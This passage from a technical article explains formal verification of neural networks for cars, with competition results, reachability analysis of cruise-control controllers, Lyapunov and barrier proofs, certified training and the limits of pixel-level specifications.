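| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, which can compute the bounds for many cases at once. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, which the tool improves step by step, much as training improves weights. The β refers to a technique that includes the condition of each split, such as "x₁ + x₂ is positive", when computing the bounds. The tool also won in 2025 under the same scoring, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues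 (2025).

The winner settled 94 per cent of the tasks in the main track. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, the original runs in 2017 took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes each, although faster hardware accounts for part of the speed-up.

A verifier may settle a smaller share of a carmaker's questions than the 94 per cent in these results. The participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the main track, and most teams tune their tools to individual benchmarks. On 60 tasks that the organisers' colleague Konstantin Kaulen selected to include many hard ones, the winner solved 38.

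Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its output. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so replacing x with it leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but adds two ReLUs that are undecided whenever x can take either sign. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University used this principle to build a benchmark, with a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. Two suppliers could therefore deliver networks that drive identically, but a property might be provable for only one of them in the time available.

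### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a large program, and it can be wrong like any other. The last column of the table roughly shows how often this happens, but it combines two kinds of failure. A tool may have claimed a proof of a false property, which could put a dangerous network on the road, or it may have reported a violation without a valid counterexample, which wastes some of an engineer's time.

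One benchmark of small sentence classifiers accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58. The two leading tools found that 418 of the benchmark's properties are true and 662 are false. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the true ones, which leaves only 28, so at least 58 of its 86 errors must concern false properties. The totals don't show whether NeuralSAT claimed to have proved these or gave counterexamples that failed the check. A new tool called Agate had the most errors in the competition, 955, but only because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples.

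The competition probably misses some errors too. Nobody knows the right answer to most tasks in advance, so a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs near the most promising ones, and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", but the organisers credited it with 204 proved properties and only two errors.

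Tools in the competition gave contradictory results on an adaptive cruise control benchmark in the secondary track. Of its 50 tasks, the winner proved the property in 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found a counterexample in 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property received both a proof and a counterexample. Neither side lost points. Under the rules, a counterexample whose output misses the required range by no more than 0.0001 earns full credit, to allow for rounding, but doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof.

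Two benchmarks can expose faults in verifiers, though passing them doesn't prove that a verifier has none. For the first, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 logical formulas with known answers into networks, using a method based on Katz and colleagues' construction. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, made 14 errors. The second, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. The winner's only error and eight of NeuralSAT's errors occurred on SoundnessBench.

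### Proofs that another program can check

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes proving the verifier itself correct as commonly intractable, because verifiers are complex programs optimised for speed. Instead, the verifier can output its proof for a much simpler program to check. An accepted result can then be trusted even if the verifier has bugs, as long as the checker rejects every faulty proof.

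Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output. Showing that no counterexample exists takes a longer proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual format, a tree that records every case split, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The multipliers combine the linear constraints of that case into an obvious contradiction. In the example, one branch ends with y = x₁ + x₂. Multiplying the constraints x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 by 1 each and adding them gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the assumption that y > 2.5. In the branch where y = 2x₁, multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives the same bound. The Farkas lemma, a result in linear algebra, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict one another.

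The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right network and specification, that the splits cover every case, and that the multipliers in each branch produce a contradiction. It needs no search and, according to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), no division. If a branch fails the check, the checker warns the user, who may be able to replace that part of the proof with one from another solver. The verifier Marabou produces such proofs. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), it also records the bounds it derives along the way, each with its own multipliers.

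A drawback of written proofs is their size. To prove one ACAS Xu property on 41 networks, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits, or roughly 37,000 per network. A written proof for one of these networks would need about as many branches, each with its own multipliers.

The checker also has to be trustworthy. Marabou's built-in checker is an ordinary C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic. Researchers have since developed a checker that has itself been proved correct mathematically, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it the first for neural network verification. Competition entrants don't yet have to supply proofs that a property holds, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

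A team at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The tool made no recorded errors. With a checkable proof, an assessor could accept its results without having to trust code that an AI system wrote.

### Robustness and safety

Many of the proofs in the competition concern robustness. A robustness specification requires the network's decision on one input, such as a photograph, to stay the same when each input value changes by at most a fixed amount, the perturbation radius ε. Such specifications are popular because engineers can write them without defining what a pedestrian looks like.

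For the same reason, robustness is only loosely connected with safety. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is robust at any radius. If a network classifies a particular pedestrian as a post, a robustness proof for that image guarantees that it will still do so when the image changes slightly. A proof for 1,000 photographs covers small changes to those photographs, not the scenes a car will encounter on the road. The changes are often tiny. In one of the competition's image benchmarks, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

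More specific properties are closer to what engineers care about, but they may be wrong too. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks they tested. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the specification was wrong. A counterexample to another property confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network. In both cases the verifier returned a counterexample, and people had to decide whether to change the network or the specification.

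Even a correct proof of a well-chosen property covers only one decision at a time. Katz and colleagues proved that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Their proof does not show whether an aircraft that keeps following the advice avoids a collision.

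## Fully connected networks as controllers

Small fully connected controllers have few inputs, and each input is a physical quantity with a unit. This makes them the easiest networks to analyze when checking whether a vehicle stays safe while it follows a network's commands for several seconds.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an annual comparison of programs that verify control systems containing neural networks. One of its benchmarks is an adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but keeps its distance from the car ahead. The network has five inputs: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. Its only output is an acceleration command. "Keep a safe distance" becomes a formula:

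distance ≥ 10 m + 1.4 s · own speed

At 30 m/s the car must stay at least 52 metres behind. With so few inputs, splitting the input ranges also works well.

The network outputs only commands. The distance between the two cars results from many commands in succession, so a proof about that distance has to include the motion of both cars.

### Following a set of states through time

The set of all states that a system can get into from given starting states is its reachable set. Verifiers compute it in a loop, and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) describes the usual form for a vehicle whose controller issues commands at fixed intervals:

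1. Take a set of possible states, such as a range of distances and speeds.
2. Compute bounds on the command that the network can output for any state in the set, for example with linear bounds.
3. Hold the command constant for one control period and push the whole set through the vehicle equations.
4. Use the resulting set as the start of the next period, and repeat until the time horizon ends.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the horizon. The third step has to cover every moment of the period, since a collision can happen between commands. For this, many tools use Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error bound.

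*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) states that exact reachable sets are intractable to compute for nonlinear systems with neural networks. Verifiers therefore compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain the exact ones. As with loose bounds on a single network, an overlap between the larger set and the unsafe states does not show whether the system can actually reach an unsafe state.

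A one-variable example shows how quickly the excess can grow. Let v be the difference between a car's speed and its set speed, in metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds a small network computes the acceleration

a = ReLU(−v) − ReLU(v)

which always equals −v. After each period,

next v = v + 0.1a = 0.9v

If v starts between −1 and 1, it lies within 0.005 of zero after 50 periods, or five seconds. A verifier that uses plain intervals records only that v and a both lie between −1 and 1, not that a is negative whenever v is positive, so it computes that the next v lies between −1.1 and 1.1. After 50 periods its interval reaches from −117 to 117, a speed error of more than 400 km/h.

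Linear bounds keep the connection between v and a. Suppose they place a within 0.05 of −v. The largest possible speed error r then becomes 0.9r + 0.005 in each period, and after 50 periods it is about 0.055. The bounds are still ten times too wide, but they no longer grow, because the controller shrinks errors from earlier periods. In a system that multiplied deviations by 1.1 in each period, the same small errors would add up to 5.8 m/s over 50 periods.

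With several variables, the shape of the set matters too. After a few seconds of driving, the faster cars in a set tend to be closest to the car ahead. A box that encloses the set also contains slow cars at short distances and fast cars at long ones, and the next step carries these impossible combinations forward. The verifier CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses more flexible shapes that preserve some relationships between variables.

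A verifier can also analyze several control periods as one problem. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this symbolic reachability analysis, and calls the step-by-step method concrete reachability analysis. The symbolic method loses less information, but the problem grows with the number of periods, so 50 periods of a network with 100 units produce a problem with 5,000 units.

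### The cruise control benchmark

Each car in the benchmark obeys three equations, in which a prime stands for the rate of change:

position′ = speed

speed′ = acceleration

acceleration′ = −2 · acceleration + 2 · command − 0.0001 · speed²

The acceleration follows the command with a lag of about half a second, and the last term stands for air drag. The car ahead starts between 79 and 100 metres away at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The following car drives at 30 to 30.2 m/s, so the required distance is at most 52.28 metres at the start. The car ahead then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². The network has five layers of 20 units and issues a command every 0.1 seconds. The task is to prove that the following car keeps the required distance for five seconds.

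All four tools in the 2026 comparison proved it. The table also gives their times for two harder tasks, a robot that must drive around an obstacle to a goal and a quadrotor that must climb to a set height:

| Tool | Cruise control | Robot, standard training | Robot, trained on sets | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.2 s | 412 s | 2.3 s | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s | 135 s | 22 s | 3,466 s |
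| immrax | 0.12 s | no result | 33 s | no result |
| JuliaReach | 0.49 s | not proved | 7.6 s | not proved |

immrax had the fastest time, but it solved a slightly different problem because it models the network as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. This difference can change the result. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that the controller meets the specification, while immrax found a violation under continuous feedback.

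The cruise control task is also easier than it sounds, because a following car that ignored the braking ahead and held 30.2 m/s would still pass. In five seconds it would cover 151 metres, and the car ahead would cover about 139. Even from the shortest starting distance, about 67 metres would remain, well above the required 52.28. The car would first break the rule after about 6.6 seconds, when the benchmark is over. The proof therefore doesn't show that the network brakes when it has to, though it does exclude some dangerous behaviour. A network that commanded a constant +2 m/s² would end up about 47 metres behind, at a speed that requires over 64.

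Closed-loop analysis can also show that a controller is unsafe. One benchmark covers ten seconds of flight in which a pilot follows advice from nine small collision avoidance networks. The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed four initial climb rates, assuming that the pilot always chooses the least favourable acceleration the advice permits. They proved that the aircraft keeps the required distance for one climb rate and found violations for the other three.

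### Limits of size, time and control rate

No network in the comparison has more than 1,000 units or five hidden layers. The largest number of inputs is 12, for a model aeroplane. A network that takes camera images as input is far outside this range.

A high control rate makes the analysis harder, since each control step can add to the excess. One benchmark balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds with a new command every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 control steps, ten times as many as in the cruise control task. CORA succeeded only when each range of starting values was reduced to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original starting set. CROWN-Reach reached no verdict. In a spacecraft docking task, the simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", and no tool has verified the full task. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the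 difficulty to the task's nonlinear safety rule, which ties the permitted speed to the distance.

Tools often split the starting set and analyse each part separately. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor task only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

Training can make a controller much easier to verify. Both robot controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units, but the developers trained one of them on small sets of states instead of individual states, adjusting the weights according to the network's response to each whole set. With this training, CORA's time fell from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 parts instead of 640. This is probably because the training discourages large differences between the commands for neighbouring states, so the reachable set spreads more slowly.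 Planning for a proof before training the network may therefore save a carmaker more time than buying a faster verifier afterwards.

### Proofs for a drive of any length

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) objects that a guarantee for a few seconds is often not enough, since a cruise control must stay safe however long the trip lasts. Proving safety for an unlimited time requires an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

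A Lyapunov function is one way to find an invariant. It assigns a number V to every state, with V = 0 at the target and V > 0 everywhere else, and it has to satisfy

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(state)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. In the speed example, V = |v| works with κ = 0.1, because the next v is 0.9v. Checking a single control period for all v between −1 and 1 proves that the speed error never exceeds 1 m/s and shrinks towards zero, however long the drive lasts. The step-by-step interval method could not even prove this for 0.2 seconds.

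For a real vehicle, V is often a second neural network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, combine the controller, the vehicle equations and V into one large formula, which the verifier α,β-CROWN can bound like any other network. One complication is that the verifier works on boxes, while the set of states with V below some limit ρ usually has a curved border. Li and colleagues therefore check that every state in a surrounding box meets at least one of two conditions:

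- V is at least ρ, so the state lies outside the invariant and doesn't matter.
- V shrinks by the required factor, and the next state is still in the box.

Without the requirement to stay in the box, the vehicle could jump to a state that the verifier never checked. States very close to the target are also hard to verify, because the required decrease there is smaller than the verifier's error. The usual remedy is to exclude a small region around the target and prove only that the vehicle enters it and stays there.

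The method can include disturbances. If wind or a slope changes the speed by up to 0.05 m/s per period, the next error in the example can be as large as 0.9 · |v| + 0.05. Once the error is at most 0.5, it stays within that bound, since 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5.

Finding V is the difficult part. Developers can train it together with the controller, let the verifier search for counterexamples, add these to the training data and repeat. If this fails, developers still don't know whether the controller is stable.

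A car that eventually settles at the right distance could still hit the car ahead on the way there. A barrier certificate rules out the collision directly. It is a function h that is positive in the safe states, zero on their border and negative outside, and it satisfies

h′ ≥ −α · h

with a fixed α > 0, wherever h is zero or positive. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 m/s and a margin of 1 metre by at most 1 m/s. At the border it may not shrink at all, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there.

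Verifying such functions has been difficult. In 2024 Teuber and colleagues found that related work on proofs with no time limit had handled only networks of up to about 30 units and, for continuous motion, only simple linear controllers. Li and colleagues have newer methods, but their example of a continuous-time Lyapunov proof is for an oscillator with two state variables.

### Reusing what engineers know about braking

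For some driving tasks, engineers already know an invariant, so it doesn't have to be learned. Suppose a car is approaching another that drives at constant speed, with closing speed c and maximum braking B. If the car brakes as hard as it can, the gap shrinks by c²/(2B) before the car stops closing in. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and with B = 5 m/s², that is 10 metres. If the controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds, waiting for the next command before braking shrinks the gap by another metre. The controller may therefore wait only if the gap is more than 11 metres.

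Teuber and colleagues use this kind of knowledge to avoid analysing the network and the vehicle together. They first prove, using a theorem prover, that any controller that obeys certain limits on its acceleration never causes a collision. From this proof they derive a formula that relates the network's inputs to its output. A network verifier then checks the formula for every state in the invariant. If the check succeeds, the guarantee also holds for the network, however long it runs.

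The formula contains squares, such as c², which most network verifiers can't handle. The method encloses these curves between straight pieces and examines exactly those regions where a violation seems possible. On the cruise control example, the program either proved safety or listed all the regions with counterexamples, in 47 to 300 seconds depending on the network and settings.

The largest networks the researchers verified had 270 ReLUs. These were eight aircraft networks, one for each previous piece of advice, and six of them gave advice that could lead to a near-collision with an aircraft in level flight. The researchers also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but only verification revealed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not cope with some unlikely gusts.

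The cruise control proof assumes that the car ahead never changes its speed. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark, the car ahead brakes, but the proof covers only the first five seconds. An engineer would want a guarantee that holds for the whole trip even if the car ahead brakes. The braking-distance argument can be extended to this case if the car ahead has a known maximum deceleration, but the network then has to pass a stricter check.

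### Monotone controllers

Many sensible rules for a controller concern only the direction in which its output changes. For instance, the network should never brake less because the distance shrinks or the closing speed rises. A function is monotone in an input if raising that input can only move the output in one direction.

A designer can build this property into a fully connected network by allowing no negative weights after the inputs. Raising an input then can't lower the output of any unit in any layer. For an input with the opposite effect, such as the distance, the network receives its negative. A single unit is enough for an example, with the closing speed c in metres per second and the distance d in metres:

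braking = ReLU(0.2c − 0.1d + 0.5)

For a closing speed c of 5 m/s and a distance d of 10 metres, the output is 0.5, or half of full braking. A higher closing speed or shorter distance never gives less braking, so this one calculation proves the rule from the first section that the car must brake at least half as hard as it can when the distance is below 10 metres and the closing speed is above 5 m/s. The same holds when such a network has many layers. The smallest and largest outputs over any box of inputs lie at two opposite corners, so the verifier gets exact bounds by running the network twice.

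Similarly, if a larger starting state of the closed loop always leads to a larger next state, the trajectories from the two extreme starting states enclose all others. Few vehicles behave this way. Mixed monotone methods, for which immrax was originally designed, separate the increasing and decreasing effects in each equation. They then simulate an enlarged system whose variables are the lower and upper bounds of the original variables. A single trajectory of this system bounds the reachable set.

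ReLU networks without negative weights can only produce curves that bend upwards, so braking could not level off as it approaches its maximum unless the designer adds other nonlinearities or limits the output afterwards. A developer can also train without the restriction on weights and use a verifier to check whether the finished network is monotone, but that requires the harder proof. Monotonicity alone doesn't make a controller safe, since a network that never brakes is also monotone.

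### Imperfect cars and sensors

All these proofs are about equations. The cruise control equations leave out hills, gear changes and slippery roads, and in them the network receives the exact distance and speed. Errors in these assumptions don't all have the same effect.

Small errors with a known limit do little harm because the proof can include them, though this enlarges the reachable set and reduces the margin. If the speed measurement in the earlier example is wrong by up to 0.2 m/s, the disturbance per period is at most 0.02 m/s, and the speed error eventually stays within about 0.2 m/s. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) covers controllers that don't know their exact state.

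Errors in the vehicle equations can be much larger. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 6.25 metres to remove a closing speed of 10 m/s, but on an icy road that allows only 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres. A proof based on the dry-road value therefore does not establish that a car 15 metres away can avoid a collision on ice. Engineers can assume the worst grip in the operational design domain, but the car will then keep very long distances on dry roads unless it can estimate the grip reliably.

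A car steered by a verified neural network can still crash when its sensors give faulty measurements. *Case Study* (2019) reports tests of verified controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car that steered through corridors using a laser scanner. With all reflective surfaces covered, the car drove safely in roughly 90 per cent of the runs, and faulty laser measurements caused the remaining crashes. It crashed more often when the surfaces were uncovered. The verified model did not include these reflections, and the researchers could not train a controller that coped with them, even in simulation.

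*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a later paper on the same type of car, replaces the ideal scanner with a model of scanner errors learned from real scans. It adds a filter for hostile disturbances and then verifies whether the car gets around the track safely. This assumption about sensing is more realistic, but the guarantee still holds only for measurement errors that the learned model can reproduce. A new kind of reflective wall could therefore invalidate it, even if the network and the car stayed the same.

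## Proving properties of convolutional networks

The controllers in the closed-loop comparison had at most 12 inputs. A convolutional network that processes camera images has thousands or millions of inputs and far more ReLUs than those controllers, so its size is an obvious obstacle to a proof. The other obstacle is the lack of a specification for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, which a faster verifier would not provide.

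### Convolution as a matrix

The zeros and repeated weights of a convolutional layer form a regular pattern in its weight matrix W. For a signal of five samples and a filter with the weights k₁, k₂ and k₃, W looks like this:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | k₂ | k₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | k₁ | k₂ | k₃ | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | k₁ | k₂ | k₃ | 0 |
| y₄ | 0 | 0 | k₁ | k₂ | k₃ |
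| y₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | k₁ | k₂ |

The image classifier VGG-16 shows how much storage this pattern saves. Its input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, and its first layer has 64 filters of 3 × 3. Written out in full, W for this layer would have about 480 billion entries and take up 1.9 terabytes. Only about 87 million entries are nonzero, and they take at most 1,728 different values.

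A verifier can compute bounds without writing W out. Suppose each input lies within some radius of a known value, with the values in a list c and the radii in a list r. Before the ReLU, each output lies within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. Both products are convolutions, so interval bounds for a layer take about as much computation as running the layer twice.

The zeros also limit how many units a small change can affect. If one pixel changes, at most 576 of the 3.2 million units in VGG-16's first layer can change, and at most 1,600 in the second. The other units in these layers stay constant, so the verifier never has to split on their ReLUs. This advantage shrinks in deeper layers, where each unit depends on a larger part of the image, and disappears in the final fully connected layers.

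Sharing weights across positions doesn't reduce the number of cases to check. The same filter may cover bright sky at one position and a dark kerb at another, so its ReLU can be active at the first and undecided at the second. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs.

### Max pooling and thousands of inputs

Many convolutional networks shrink the image between layers with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, usually 2 × 2. The larger of two numbers can be written with a ReLU:

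max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

A window of four values needs three such steps. VGG-16 has about 1.5 million windows, so its pooling adds the equivalent of 4.6 million ReLUs, which increases the network's total by a third. A window causes no difficulty if the same value is the largest of the four for every input in the set. When the four values are nearly equal, as on a smooth road surface, even a small perturbation can change which one is largest.

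Average pooling is linear, so it adds no cases to the proof. A designer can also avoid pooling by moving the filters two pixels at a time, as NVIDIA did in the first three layers of PilotNet.

Splitting the input ranges is impractical for networks with thousands of inputs. Halving the range of each of the 8,112 inputs of a tiny colour image would produce 2^8112 subproblems, a number with 2,442 digits, so verifiers split on the ReLUs instead.

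### Image networks in the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition included several image networks. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on five of these benchmarks, according to the detailed results that Ladner and colleagues published:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Tasks | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
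| Reduced YOLO detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The winner settled every task only for the largest network, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 tasks allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and when only a few pixels can change, most of the early ReLUs are fixed as active or inactive. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the proposers removed images that a simple bound calculation could settle.

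The YOLO benchmark is the closest to what a car needs, because its network detects objects rather than only classifying images. The network is a simplified version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core. It divides an image of 52 × 52 pixels into 13 × 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 845 boxes. The property holds if, for every permitted change to the image, the network still detects the same object in at least one box with enough confidence. It allows any number of false detections elsewhere. A camera image of 1280 × 720 pixels has about 340 times as many inputs, and a production detector also has a much larger core.

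The traffic-sign networks are small but performed worst. They are binarised, meaning their weights, and usually also the values passed between layers, are restricted to −1 and 1. This saves memory and energy, but it replaces the ReLU with a function that jumps from −1 to 1, so a tiny uncertainty in the input can become the largest possible uncertainty in the output. For example, if the input lies between −0.001 and 0.001, a ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.001, but a binarised unit can output either −1 or 1.

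No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of them, although two of the three networks correctly recognise over 95 per cent of German test signs. The benchmark uses only three images per network, each with five perturbation radii, so it doesn't measure what share of signs is vulnerable.

Finding counterexamples is possible at larger scales than proving that none exist. A Collins Aerospace benchmark in the secondary track has about 1.2 million inputs, nearly half as many as a 1280 × 720 colour image. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties. Because all six properties are false, the results don't show whether any tool could complete a proof at this size.

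### Certified training and its price

Certified training can make an image network easier to verify by including interval bounds in the training. For each training image, the program computes bounds on the network's class scores over all images within the perturbation radius ε. It takes the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for the others, then adjusts the weights to improve this worst case. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow.

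Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks for the competition with MTL-IBP, which combines the worst-case loss from the intervals with the loss on a perturbed image that an attack has found, because training on intervals alone tends to restrict the network too much. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200 classes.

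| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

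Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proved that no change within the radius alters the classification. A radius of 2/255 is less than one per cent of the brightness range, and 8/255 is about three per cent.

Training a network for a guarantee makes it much less accurate. Convolutional networks with ordinary training classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network trained for a guarantee gets about one image in six wrong at the smaller radius and more than four in ten wrong at the larger one. No carmaker could use a classifier this inaccurate, even with a guarantee.

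The timeouts make the two networks at 2/255 hard to compare. If each network were robust on every image that timed out, the true robust accuracy would be 72.62 per cent for the normal network and 74.61 per cent for the wide one. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy. At 1,000 seconds each, the 2,994 timeouts across all six networks took about 35 days of computation without producing an answer.

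Certified training also works for networks that output a number. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, applied it to a network that locates the centre of the car's own lane at a fixed height in the image. The input images are grey, measure 320 × 128 pixels, and were made from a public set of motorway pictures. People who label the same 1,280-pixel-wide image twice often place the lane centre 10 pixels apart, so Cheng allows a tolerance and penalises only the part of the output range outside it. If the tolerance runs from −1 to 4 and the computed bounds from −2 to 5.5, the bounds overshoot by 1 and 1.5, and the penalty is the average of these two amounts, 1.25.

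Cheng's method perturbs the values in a late layer, called features, instead of the pixels. The bounds then pass through only a few layers, so they stay fairly tight. If the total penalty reaches zero, the network's output is within the tolerance for any image whose features are close enough to those of a training image. But we can only check whether a new image meets this condition by running the network on it, so we can't use the limit on features to list the road scenes that the guarantee covers.

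### Lipschitz bounds

If a network has a Lipschitz bound L and no input value changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than L · ε. The same L holds for every possible image, so engineers have to compute it only once.

For a convolutional layer with one filter, the factor is the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights, regardless of the size of the image. With several filters, it is the largest of these sums. For example, the filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 has a factor of 4. The alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 is multiplied by this full factor, since each output away from the ends is 4 or −4. ReLU and max pooling never increase the largest change, so they have a factor of 1. Multiplying the factors of all the layers gives a valid L for the network.

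Suppose a classifier has L = 50 and "pedestrian" leads the next class by 3 points. At ε = 2/255, each score can change by at most 0.39, so the lead can shrink by at most 0.78, and the decision is safe. At ε = 8/255, the bound allows the lead to shrink by 3.14, so it no longer proves that the decision is safe.

Multiplying the factors usually gives a number that is far too large. In the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), each of the two layers has a factor of 2, so the product is 4, but the true value for the whole network is 2 because the two layers never fully amplify the same change. In a 16-layer network like VGG-16, a factor of 2 per layer would give a product of 65,536, which would allow a score to move by 257 points when each pixel changes by one brightness level out of 255.

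Developers can keep L small by limiting the factor of every layer during training. With L = 1, the network needs no verifier, because any lead greater than 2ε is enough. The restriction also prevents the network from reacting strongly to small but important details, such as a distant cyclist who differs only slightly in brightness from the road. A binarised network has no finite L, because the outputs of its units jump between two values.

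### Why pixels make a poor specification

All the guarantees so far concern small changes to known images or features. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that no established method exists for mathematically modelling the wide range of real images a system might encounter.

Increasing the perturbation radius does not solve this. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image lies within 0.5 of a uniformly mid-grey one, so a classifier robust at radius 0.5 around every image would have to give all images the same answer. But when a pedestrian in dark clothes moves by one pixel in front of a white wall, some pixels along the outline change by more than 0.5. A radius large enough to include this harmless movement would therefore also include images of entirely different things.

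Allowing every possible image as input does not work either. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a verifier then always finds counterexamples that look nothing like a road, such as images without any texture. Experts reject these counterexamples, so the engineer learns nothing about driving from them.

Another approach starts from a physical change and computes which values each pixel can take. A competition benchmark does this with simulated camera movements, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties and refuted six. But the movements are very small, and the computed ranges treat pixels as independent, so they include images in which one edge of a chair has moved and the other has not. The number of such images grows with the size of the movement.

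### A learned test for the input condition

Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". They worked on a network from Audi that computes the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. The network served as a backup to a conventional perception system. It is easy to write a formula for the forbidden output, but not for the condition that the road bends strongly to the right.

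A second, small network learned this condition from examples that people had labelled. This network, called a characteriser, takes the features in a late layer of the Audi network as input and outputs yes or no. The verifier then searches for feature values for which the characteriser outputs yes and the remaining layers produce the forbidden output. It skips the earlier layers, so it doesn't have to analyse the millions of units near the image.

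Without those layers, however, the verifier has no information about which feature values can occur. Cheng and colleagues took the range of each feature in the training data, which came from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. These ranges alone were often too loose, so in some cases the researchers also recorded the differences between neighbouring features. If two features both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, the ranges allow one to be 0 while the other is 1, but the recorded difference rules this out. A runtime monitor has to check the features of every new image and warn when they fall outside the recorded limits.

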